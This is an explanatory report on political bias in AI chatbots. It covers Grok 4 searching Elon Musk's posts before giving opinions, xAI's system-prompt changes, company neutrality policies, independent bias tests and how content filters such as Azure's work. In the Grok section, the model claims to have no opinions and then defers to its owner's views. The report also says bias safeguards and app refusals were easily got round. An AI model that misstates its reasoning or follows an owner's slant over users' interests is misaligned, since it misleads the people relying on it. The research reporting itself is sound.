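Within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes checked Musk's views before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. In its reasoning log, Grok first wrote that it has no personal opinions. It then searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, explaining that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

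According to MacRumors, the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer to a question about the same conflict concerned Musk's views. The news agency AFP found that Grok searched for Musk's views on some questions but not on most, Space Daily reported. When AFP asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok searched polls and then Musk's posts, which didn't mention the election. Its answer still included a warning that Zohran Mamdani's proposed $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that a question about the best type of mango prompted no such search.

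Willison found no instruction to do this when he asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions to its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the system prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so when a user asked for its opinion, it searched for Musk's.

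Grok's response depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Willison asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok ran five searches and produced a table comparing both sides' arguments rather than the one-word answer he had requested. Because the response changed with the pronoun, it fails the condition that a stance should hold across wordings.

xAI confirmed most of Willison's guess on 15 July. It said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and then searched for what the company or Musk had said. Grok had a similar problem when users asked for its surname. It doesn't have one, so it searched the web, where it found the "MechaHitler" meme from the week before. An embarrassing answer by Grok 3 had become source material for Grok 4.

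xAI first added a comment to the prompt saying that following the views of Grok's developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that the company was working on a fix to the model. On 15 July it added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025).

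Someone who had read only the published instructions would have expected balanced answers. The searches came from the model's reasoning about who had made it, and users discovered them because Grok displayed that reasoning. The new instructions didn't change the model's weights, so a business that used Grok 4 without those instructions might still have got Musk's opinions.

### The plan to rewrite the training data

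Before any of this, on 21 June 2025, Musk had announced a more drastic change. He said xAI would use the next version of Grok to rewrite the entire body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. He also asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

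Grok 4 came out 18 days after the announcement, far too soon for a rewrite on that scale and a new pretraining run. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists the training data as public internet text, material from other companies, users and contractors, and "internally generated data". It also mentions filtering to remove duplicates and ensure quality. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a similar, shorter list for a model released in April 2026. Neither mentions a rewritten corpus. The internally generated data could include rewritten documents, but xAI doesn't say what it contains, so we don't know whether the company carried out any of the plan.

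It is also unclear whether such a rewrite would give Musk the politics he wants. Waight and colleagues shifted a small model's answers by adding a few thousand scripted articles, but O'Brien and colleagues' work suggests that general attitudes are hard to remove by deleting documents. Rewriting everything would be a much stronger intervention than either. But Grok would be identifying the errors, and the *Times* found that its answers on social issues still leaned left. Unless xAI corrected for this, the rewritten text could reproduce the views Musk wanted to remove.

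### Truth-seeking and neutrality

xAI's documents describe Grok as "truth-seeking", and Musk has also promised "political neutrality". The two aims can conflict. A chatbot that gives equal weight to both sides of every dispute will mislead people when one side is wrong. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes how Grok 3 began to promote fringe views on climate change that earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked about this, Grok replied that xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral could amplify minority views. Chatbots are unreliable about their own training, but the explanation is plausible.

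The February instruction is harder to defend on either ground, since it told Grok to disregard evidence because of whom the evidence criticised. Some later edits also followed Musk's opinions closely. In one case, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would fix the answer by morning, and it changed to low fertility rates, one of his main concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

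xAI has published one measurement of Grok's neutrality. For the Grok 4 card, it asked pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. An LLM judge then compared the two answers for differences in sentiment. It gave each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some bias or 1 for significant bias, and the average was 0.36. If every biased pair had scored 0.5, 72% of the pairs would have shown bias, and if every one had scored 1, 36% would have. The true share must lie between these figures. The score doesn't reveal which side the answers favoured, and it could be low for a model whose answers were equally wrong in both directions.

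The card also says that the main safeguard against political bias is the system prompt, which reduces it "sharply", though it gives no score without the prompt for comparison. So xAI relies on the system prompt to keep Grok neutral, and it moved Grok to the right by editing the system prompt. The Grok 4.20 card gives no score for political bias, but it reports that the new model follows system prompts more closely and is therefore easier to misuse through them. In tests where the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4. Those tests weren't about politics, but political instructions should also be more effective in a model that follows system prompts more closely.

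Outside tests of newer Grok versions disagree. Vetto had a simulated user hold conversations of 26 to 30 messages with each model in 54 scenarios, and a panel of four models judged the tested model's neutrality against 11 sets of criteria. Grok 4.3 did best, passing 72% of the time, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57% and GPT-5.5 at 34%.

The research group Convovo got very different results in October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections. It asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and demanded a single name. Both models could search the web. Grok declined to answer 375 of the 1,437 requests. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when Grok picked a Democrat or Republican, it chose the Republican 952 times out of 1,038, or 91.7%. GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time.

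Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor who worked on the study, thinks that GPT's preference comes mostly from its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% and the campaign group Turning Point Action's website in 23%, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). In a smaller test of 30 races without web search, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24.

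This supports Parikh's view of GPT better than his view of Grok. Turning off search mostly made Grok refuse, and three answers are too few to show which party it would otherwise prefer. The model also chooses what to search for and which results to rely on, so its training or instructions could still explain its choice of sources. A year earlier, the conservative website PJ Media (2025) had complained that Grok was recommending Democrats to users who uploaded sample ballots from Virginia. That test was informal, but the contrast suggests that Grok's recommendations can reverse when the version or the search results change.

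Convovo's result also doesn't describe what most users see, because the Grok and ChatGPT apps refused to answer the same question. Parikh says simple prompts got round the refusals, however. Asking for one name also rules out a balanced answer, so Grok could do well in Vetto's long conversations and still favour one party when forced to choose.

### What the published instructions show in 2026

In mid-2025, xAI was more open about its system prompts than most competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their leading models. xAI's collection on GitHub was still online in 2026. It contains templates for the chat assistant, the bot on X and features such as "Grok Explain", according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*.

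It is less clear whether the collection is complete or up to date. In July 2025, Willison criticised xAI for updating it by hand and suggested automatic updates whenever a new prompt went live. In April 2026, he called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, so he evidently didn't think xAI's collection qualified. In the Grok 4 card, xAI had linked to the collection and promised that the public could see Grok's explicit instructions. The Grok 4.20 card doesn't mention the collection.

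Even the API may no longer give outsiders a model without instructions. Convovo added no system prompt to its requests, but each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These tokens could be ordinary descriptions of the search tool, or they could include guidance on politics. Anyone repeating the *Times*' comparison with "Unprompted Grok" would now need a way to rule out such guidance. xAI's marketing has been openly political. Miller reported for Fox News that Musk and the company have promoted a Grok update as the only non-woke platform.

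Outsiders can still monitor a chatbot's answers without seeing its instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes regularly asking it the same questions on sensitive topics and checking whether the distribution of its answers has changed by more than chance would explain. This method would probably have detected the shifts of July 2025 within days, including those caused by instructions that xAI never published. But it can't distinguish between a new system prompt, a retrained model and a change in the search results, so someone would still have to find out which one was responsible.

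## Tuning for neutrality: what companies promise and what tests find

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise that their chatbots are politically neutral. Neutrality, like an ideology, has to come from tuning, because a model that has only been pretrained will continue a conservative essay with a conservative ending.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should not assume that users want a particular perspective because it thinks they would like to hear it. For example, someone who has complained about taxes for weeks should get the same account of a wealth tax as anyone else.

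The revision also adds guidance on using memories and earlier conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy. He reports that the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and should use that information silently or naturally when possible. This is in tension with the rule on objectivity, because a model that quietly adjusts its examples and emphasis to suit a user could easily adjust its political slant too.

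An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recommends different approaches for different kinds of question. On a factual question, the model should follow the evidence. On a moral one, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should call slavery and genocide wrong. When there are several significant views, it should make the strongest case for each and give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI's sample answer on raising taxes on the wealthy has a paragraph on revenue and fairness, another on investment and capital flight, and a closing sentence about weighing these considerations.

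The 2025 Spec also rules out refusing to discuss a polarising topic, which OpenAI calls "a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. In one example, a model asked about Tiananmen Square breaks the rule if it declines to answer or describes the square as a landmark without mentioning the massacre.

Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. By default, Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults.

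Anthropic's character training rewards Claude for respecting traditional values as well as progressive ones, and for believing that it isn't its place to push people to question their views. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

Google spokesperson Lauren Fine told *The Washington Post* that Gemini is "designed to provide balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology" (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). This leaves open what a balanced response looks like when one side has better evidence.

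### The US executive order

President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. It requires systems the government buys to demonstrate "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. To be truth-seeking, a system must answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. To be neutral, it must be a "nonpartisan" tool, and its developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

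Vendors can comply partly by disclosing, for example, a model's system prompt, specification or evaluations. In its December 2025 procurement guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models, and to obtain documentation from vendors and a way for users to report bad answers.

The order covers only federal purchases, so it gives ordinary ChatGPT users no rights, but the companies sell much the same models to the government and the public. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, but no right-wing equivalent. A model could follow the order's wording closely and still have a lean that its drafters weren't worried about.

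Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity about even-handedness to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had been reporting political-bias results for its models since February 2025, before the administration's order. But it didn't release its automated test until that November, a month after OpenAI published one.

### The companies' own scores

For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative, with a neutral version in between. On immigration, for instance, one asks why the US is "funding racist border militarization" and another says that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking then scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

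- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models stayed close to objective when the wording was neutral or slightly slanted. Emotional wording produced moderate bias, and liberal wording of this kind had a stronger effect than conservative wording. OpenAI left web search out of the test.

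*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticizes the company for never defining bias. The five faults do amount to a working definition, but most of them concern how the model treats the user or presents itself. Only uneven coverage directly concerns which side an answer helps.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The vast majority of responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, almost a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

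Anthropic's test with opposing requests gave these results for models from 2025:

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The Claude models were tested with their usual system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. This may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini scored highest without one. The judges also disagreed about some answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a judge, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

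A high score here means the model helps both sides equally well when each asks. A model could earn one by writing equally fierce essays for and against higher taxes. The score doesn't show what the model would answer if someone asked it directly whether taxes should rise.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

*The Washington Post* asked that sort of question in June 2026. Schaul took more than two dozen political questions from a study by Dartmouth and Stanford researchers and put them to six models through their APIs. He told the models to answer in at most 30 words and avoid the first person. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. To check consistency, the *Post* also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

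OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and introducing single-payer health care. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Google's model presented both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the two American models as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

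Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Arya, Gab's supposedly conservative chatbot, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. This seems to contradict Torba's claim that Arya reliably takes right-leaning positions. However, the *Post* supplied its own system prompt, and Gab's list of beliefs may apply only in Gab's app. If so, the *Post* tested the underlying model without its conservative instructions, and the result supports the view that Arya's politics come from those instructions.

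The companies disputed the results. OpenAI could not replicate them, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic's spokesperson said that people don't normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. This objection has some merit, because OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy is several times longer than the *Post* allowed, and the ban on the first person made it harder for a model to withhold an opinion.

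But Gemini's answers showed that 30 words are enough for one argument on each side. A short limit means a model must leave something out, and GPT-5.5 usually left out the right-leaning argument. The exact percentages are less reliable, because there were so few questions that a single one could change a percentage by up to four points.

### Swedish writing tasks

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports how six models handled 107 issues from that year's Swedish election campaign, such as whether to nationalise schools or cut taxes. Researchers gave 77 writing tasks, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, to Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok. The models produced just over 148,000 texts, which is consistent with three for every combination of model, issue and task. The researchers classified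 each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared the results with the positions of the parties in parliament.

No model consistently favoured one party, and most were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT stood out for mostly writing neutral, balanced texts. Grok differed considerably from the others on migration, crime and gender, and Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, sees more of Musk's values in its texts. When told to argue for or against a proposal, the models largely did so.

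A middle position could come from opposite leans cancelling out, as with DepolarizingGPT's scores. GPT's neutral texts are better evidence of neutrality because they don't depend on such cancelling.

### ChatGPT with and without memory

The *Post* and Chalmers both tested models that knew nothing about the user. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in the last four days before the midterm elections. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about the candidates' positions on an issue, and others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters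 most.

To allow for randomness, the researchers compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers without memory. They used two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to rate each answer's slant from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without indicating whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

Turning on memory increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. The judges found only 2 open endorsements among 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

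These results are preliminary, and the shift is too small for most users to notice. The true effect of personalisation could be somewhat larger, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The shift may also be larger than average for people whose past conversations reveal a lot about their politics.

The direction of the finding matters more than its size. None of these users had asked ChatGPT for a partisan perspective, and OpenAI had published its rule against inferring one two days before the study began. If the finding holds up, ChatGPT departed from that rule slightly but systematically.

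### Why the tests disagree

OpenAI's models look very different depending on the test. The table includes Convovo's test from before the US midterms.

| Test | What the model had to write | Result for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | A 30-word answer, through the API | Only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time |
| Convovo | One candidate's name, through the API | The Democrat in 97.4% of its choices between the main parties |
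| Chalmers | Analyses, opinion pieces and posts about Swedish issues | Mostly neutral texts |
| Princeton | Ordinary answers in users' own accounts | 2 endorsements in 576 answers |

The test format probably explains much of the contrast, though the versions of the model differ too. Questionnaires and forced choices measure the stance a model takes when it has to take one, while longer writing tasks measure which arguments it presents when it has room for several. A model can strongly prefer one of two options and still describe both fairly. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI's sample reply to a user who insists that the model pick a side is to flip an imaginary coin. A model that chose at random would have picked Democrats in about half of Convovo's races. OpenAI's training has apparently taught the model to give balanced explanations without making it indifferent between the sides.

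A test through the API also leaves out part of the product. The instructions that make the Claude app more even-handed don't apply there, and the ChatGPT app refused to answer Convovo's question. The *Post*'s results are therefore a better guide to the models' weights, while Princeton's are a better guide to what ChatGPT users read. The API results matter too, because other companies build their own products on the same models.

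What counts as the middle depends on the country. Support for single-payer health care is a left-wing position in the United States, while it can be a moderate one in Sweden and Denmark, which already have tax-funded health care. But national differences don't explain everything. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues report in University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) that popular chatbots favoured certain parties when asked for voting advice in Denmark. They also gave the models a candidate quiz from the 2022 Danish election and placed them at the centre or to its left. Danish and Swedish politics are fairly similar, so the difference between a quiz and a writing task more likely explains the less favourable Danish result.

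Forum AI also scored answers differently. Its study put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes the study's finding that their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". A factual error alone was enough to fail an answer, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained one, so the 90% does not measure political bias. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when Gemini's answers were biased, they leaned left. This is compatible with the *Post*'s result, since a model can give one-sided answers only rarely and still lean the same way each time it does.

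Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most of their safeguards against taking political positions were easy to get round. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 were the exceptions.

Neutrality, like an ideology, should hold however a question is worded. OpenAI's models stay neutral in long answers but not in short ones. Gemini came closest to neutrality among the models in the *Post*'s test, but it still showed some bias in Forum AI's test.

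### Three kinds of neutrality

A "neutral" chatbot can mean one that treats both parties equally, one that follows the evidence even when it favors one side, or one that stays out of political disputes. These meanings could lead to different answers about whether to raise taxes on the wealthy if, for example, the best studies found that a proposed tax would raise only half the money its supporters promise.

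A chatbot that balances the parties' views would present the promised revenue as the case for the tax and the risk to investment as the case against it, in paragraphs of similar length. A chatbot that defers to evidence would tell the user that the revenue estimate is too high, which many supporters of the tax would see as bias. It would also have to say that no study can determine how much inequality is fair. A chatbot that refuses to take sides would reply that the decision belongs to voters, and might suggest reading the parties' manifestos. That reply would not tell the user that the estimate is wrong, and the balanced answer might not either.

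OpenAI's 2025 Spec combines all three. Under it, the model should make the strongest case for each view, weight its coverage by evidence and acceptance, and avoid taking a stance on moral questions. These instructions conflict in the tax example and whenever a view is popular but poorly supported. The executive order, which requires both truth-seeking and neutrality, has the same problem.

Schaul reports that many scholars argue neutrality is impossible. They say a middle position is still a position, and that it tends to benefit the stronger side. OpenAI accepts part of this argument when it calls refusal a form of agenda. A chatbot that won't discuss a new tax, for example, leaves the present tax system unchallenged.

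Balance has a related weakness, because someone has to decide which views deserve it. Gemini gave both sides even when the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for its resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Giving both sides made conquest look like an ordinary policy option, but a model can only leave out the argument for it if someone has judged that it isn't one. OpenAI makes such a judgement about slavery, and the Chalmers researchers took the range of acceptable views from the parties in the Swedish parliament.

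Following the evidence avoids some of these problems but answers only part of a political question. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the study behind the *Post*'s questions, points out that most political questions also require values. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan says the data behind AI models tends to reflect the values of Western, educated and rich societies. Those values could also affect which sources a model treats as reliable.

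Some answers are still less partisan than others. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers showed chatbot answers to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. Many people can evidently recognise a fairer answer, whether or not perfect neutrality is possible. But the study measured perceived slant, and an accurate correction may look slanted to the side it corrects. A company that trained its model on such ratings could teach it to leave corrections out.

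I think the Ideological Turing Test is a good standard for the values part of an answer, since each side can judge whether the chatbot has described its view properly. It doesn't work well for facts, because they don't depend on either side's approval. Applying the test only to values still requires deciding where facts end and values begin, and the two sides will sometimes dispute that too.

The companies' defences of neutrality are more modest than their slogans. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed instructions according to the company's own view of what is good for society. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral between philosophical positions. Where neutrality isn't possible, it aims for value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably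 comfortable with.

Budak considers neutrality only one value among several and worries more about answers that harm vulnerable people. She wants companies to state their systems' values so that users know what they are using. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that people should be able to personalise it because they disagree about what "neutral" means. A user who chooses a conservative or progressive chatbot at least knows about the slant. The Princeton users' answers moved slightly towards their own side even though they had not chosen a slant.

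## Microsoft's content filter: how a separate filtering layer works

Unlike training and system prompts, which change what a model writes, a content filter only blocks the text or lets it through. Microsoft runs such a filter around the OpenAI models it sells on Azure, its cloud service, to businesses that build their own chatbots with them.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose a school runs a history chatbot on Azure, and a pupil asks how the churches responded to the Holocaust. The school's software sends Azure the question, along with a system prompt and the earlier conversation. Classifiers rate the question as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). The default threshold is medium, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, so the filter blocks only content rated medium or high in at least one category.

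In a chat, Microsoft applies these ratings to the user's latest message. The filter would not rate instructions like those Gab wrote for Arya, but it would still rate the resulting answers.

If the filter blocks the question, Azure returns an error to the school's software. Otherwise the model starts writing, and the classifiers rate its answer too. By default, Azure holds the text back, checks it in chunks and releases each chunk that passes. When a chunk fails, the answer stops there. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes a faster mode that shows the text immediately, while the filter is still checking it. In this mode, the signal to stop can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late, so the pupil could read a paragraph or more before the software removes it.

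Each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter fails or takes too long, the answer goes out unfiltered with an error notice that the school's software has to look for.

The school decides what the pupil sees after a block, which could be an apology, a request to rephrase or nothing. Its programmers can easily tell a block from a trained refusal, because Azure marks a block with an error or the label "content_filter" but delivers a refusal as a normally completed answer. The pupil can't tell them apart unless the school's software passes that information on.

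### How religion enters the hate category

Microsoft defines hate as content that attacks a person or group, or uses discriminatory language about them, on the basis of attributes such as religion, race, nationality, sexual orientation and disability. The definition doesn't mention beliefs, so an attack on the doctrine of karma should in principle pass the filter, while a similar attack on Hindus might not. The classifier has to make that distinction from the wording alone.

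| Severity | What Microsoft puts at this level of the hate category | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Related terms in education, news, history or science | Passes |
| Low | Stereotypes and prejudiced opinions; slurs quoted in research | Passes |
| Medium | Insults, mockery of a group's attributes, claims that a group is inferior, Holocaust denial | Blocked |
| High | Threats, calls for violence, extremist recruitment, praise of genocide | Blocked |

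The low level also includes "positive characterization or protection" of a group. The strictest setting also blocks low-severity text, so a customer who chose it could end up blocking praise of a religion.

Microsoft's definitions don't settle whether the filter should block the pupil's question about the Holocaust. In the violence category, they count terms used in history and education as safe, but rate historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium severity, even when they don't endorse the events. The question fits both descriptions, and the default filter would block it under the second. It probably passes most of the time, since a history chatbot would otherwise be close to useless.

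### Who can change the settings

Every customer can choose a low, medium or high threshold for each category, separately for questions and answers. Turning the filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and it is not currently possible to become one, according to Microsoft's guide. Customers can also add blocklists, which make the filter act on specific terms or patterns regardless of the classifiers' ratings. The people who use the finished chatbot cannot change any of these settings.

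A low threshold blocks everything of low severity and above, while a high threshold blocks only the most severe content, so the low setting is the stricter one. Microsoft's newer documentation wrongly calls the low setting "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive". When harmless text gets blocked, Microsoft suggests checking whether the level is too restrictive and gives "High blocking" as the example. A customer who switched from high to low on that advice would block even more harmless text.

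### Google's settings and OpenAI's moderation tool

Google also offers adjustable filters to businesses that use Gemini through its API, but they have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. Google's *Safety settings* cites the model's "inherent safety" as the reason, which means that Google relies mainly on the model's trained behaviour. Google always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children. When a recent Gemini model declines an ordinary question about religion through the API, the adjustable filters are an unlikely cause unless the business has turned them on.

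Microsoft's filters rate how severe the harm in a text is, whereas Google's rate how likely the text is to be harmful. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse violence. A filter that uses probability can block a mild but obvious insult and miss a vicious one in unusual wording.

OpenAI's free moderation tool gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, including hate based on religion or caste. The developer decides what to do with the scores, including whether to block the text. OpenAI's *Moderation* warns against treating the scores as automatic blocking decisions. The tool can flag even a refusal if it discusses the harmful thing the user asked for. OpenAI also plans to keep updating the model behind the tool, so developers may need to adjust their thresholds later.

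### What a filter can't change

A filter can block a question, withhold an answer or cut it off partway. Microsoft's can also redact personal information such as phone numbers, and the developer's software can show a stock message in place of a blocked answer. Filtering does not change the model itself, so if a user rewords a blocked question and it passes, the answer will have whatever slant the model already had.

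A filter also does not stop a slanted answer that breaks no rule. A chatbot that makes only the case against a wealth tax produces text that is safe in all four of Microsoft's categories, just as Graham and colleagues' one-sided economics answers passed OpenAI's check. By Microsoft's definitions, even an openly prejudiced remark about a religion can pass at the default threshold, as long as it is not insulting.

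The filter also does not compare answers. If a chatbot writes a joke about one religion and politely declines to write one about another, the filter classifies each answer as harmless. It would have to examine both together to detect the unequal treatment.

A filter can still be one-sided in what it removes. A customer could put the names of opposition politicians on a blocklist, and a state could use such a list for censorship. The classifiers can also be one-sided unintentionally, if they make more mistakes about some groups than others.

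### How a small difference in error rates adds up

In an invented example, a chatbot receives a million messages about each of two religions. For each religion, 0.5% of the messages are hateful, and the filter catches 90% of those. But it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages about religion A and 4% of those about religion B.

| | Religion A | Religion B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages (0.5% of 1,000,000) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
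| Hateful messages blocked (90%) | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Harmless messages | 995,000 | 995,000 |
| Harmless messages blocked (1% or 4%) | 9,950 | 39,800 |
| Share of all blocked messages that were harmless | 69% | 90% |

The filter protects both groups from hate equally well, but it blocks 29,850 more harmless messages about religion B than about religion A. This difference is hard to see in its overall accuracy, which is 99% for religion A and 96% for religion B. Users would still notice it, because someone who sends 20 harmless messages has about an 18% chance of at least one block if the messages are about religion A and 56% if they are about religion B, assuming the errors are independent.

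Most blocked messages are harmless, even for religion A, because hateful messages are so rare. Wrongly blocking a small share of the 995,000 harmless messages produces more blocks than correctly blocking most of the 5,000 hateful ones.

A gap like this can arise even though the filter applies the same threshold to everyone. For example, the sentence "My neighbours are ___ and pray every morning" might score 0.3 with one religion in the blank and 0.55 with the other. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5 would then block only the second version. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would let both versions through, but also every hateful message that scores between 0.5 and 0.6.

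### Scores that depend on the group named

Real classifiers behave like this to some extent. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) cites work from the late 2010s by Dixon, Borkan and their colleagues, who found that harmless mentions of words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish" made false positives more likely. The training data is a likely cause. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) analysed HateXplain, a widely used collection of social media posts, and found that people had labelled 85% of the sentences with neutral names for minority groups as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate speech.

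In a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado, who built RightWingGPT, tested OpenAI's moderation system as it stood in January 2023 by giving it negative comments about different groups. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that comments about Muslims and about black, gay and disabled people were among the most likely to be flagged, far more so than comments about Christians and Mormons. The system also flagged negative comments about Democrats more often than ones about Republicans. Rozado thought the ranking resembled left-leaning views about which groups are vulnerable.

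The training data could produce much the same ranking without any political intent, if it contained more posts attacking Muslims than posts attacking Mormons. OpenAI's current definition of hate doesn't justify the gap between religions, because it covers religion without singling any out. It doesn't list political parties, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans can't come from that definition either.

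The same error can both shield Muslims from insults and silence harmless talk about them, so Rozado's results and the earlier ones need not show opposite biases. If the word "Muslim" raises a text's score, the filter catches more insults against Muslims and blocks more homework questions about Islam. People who see only one of these effects could reasonably accuse the filter of favouring Muslims or of discriminating against them.

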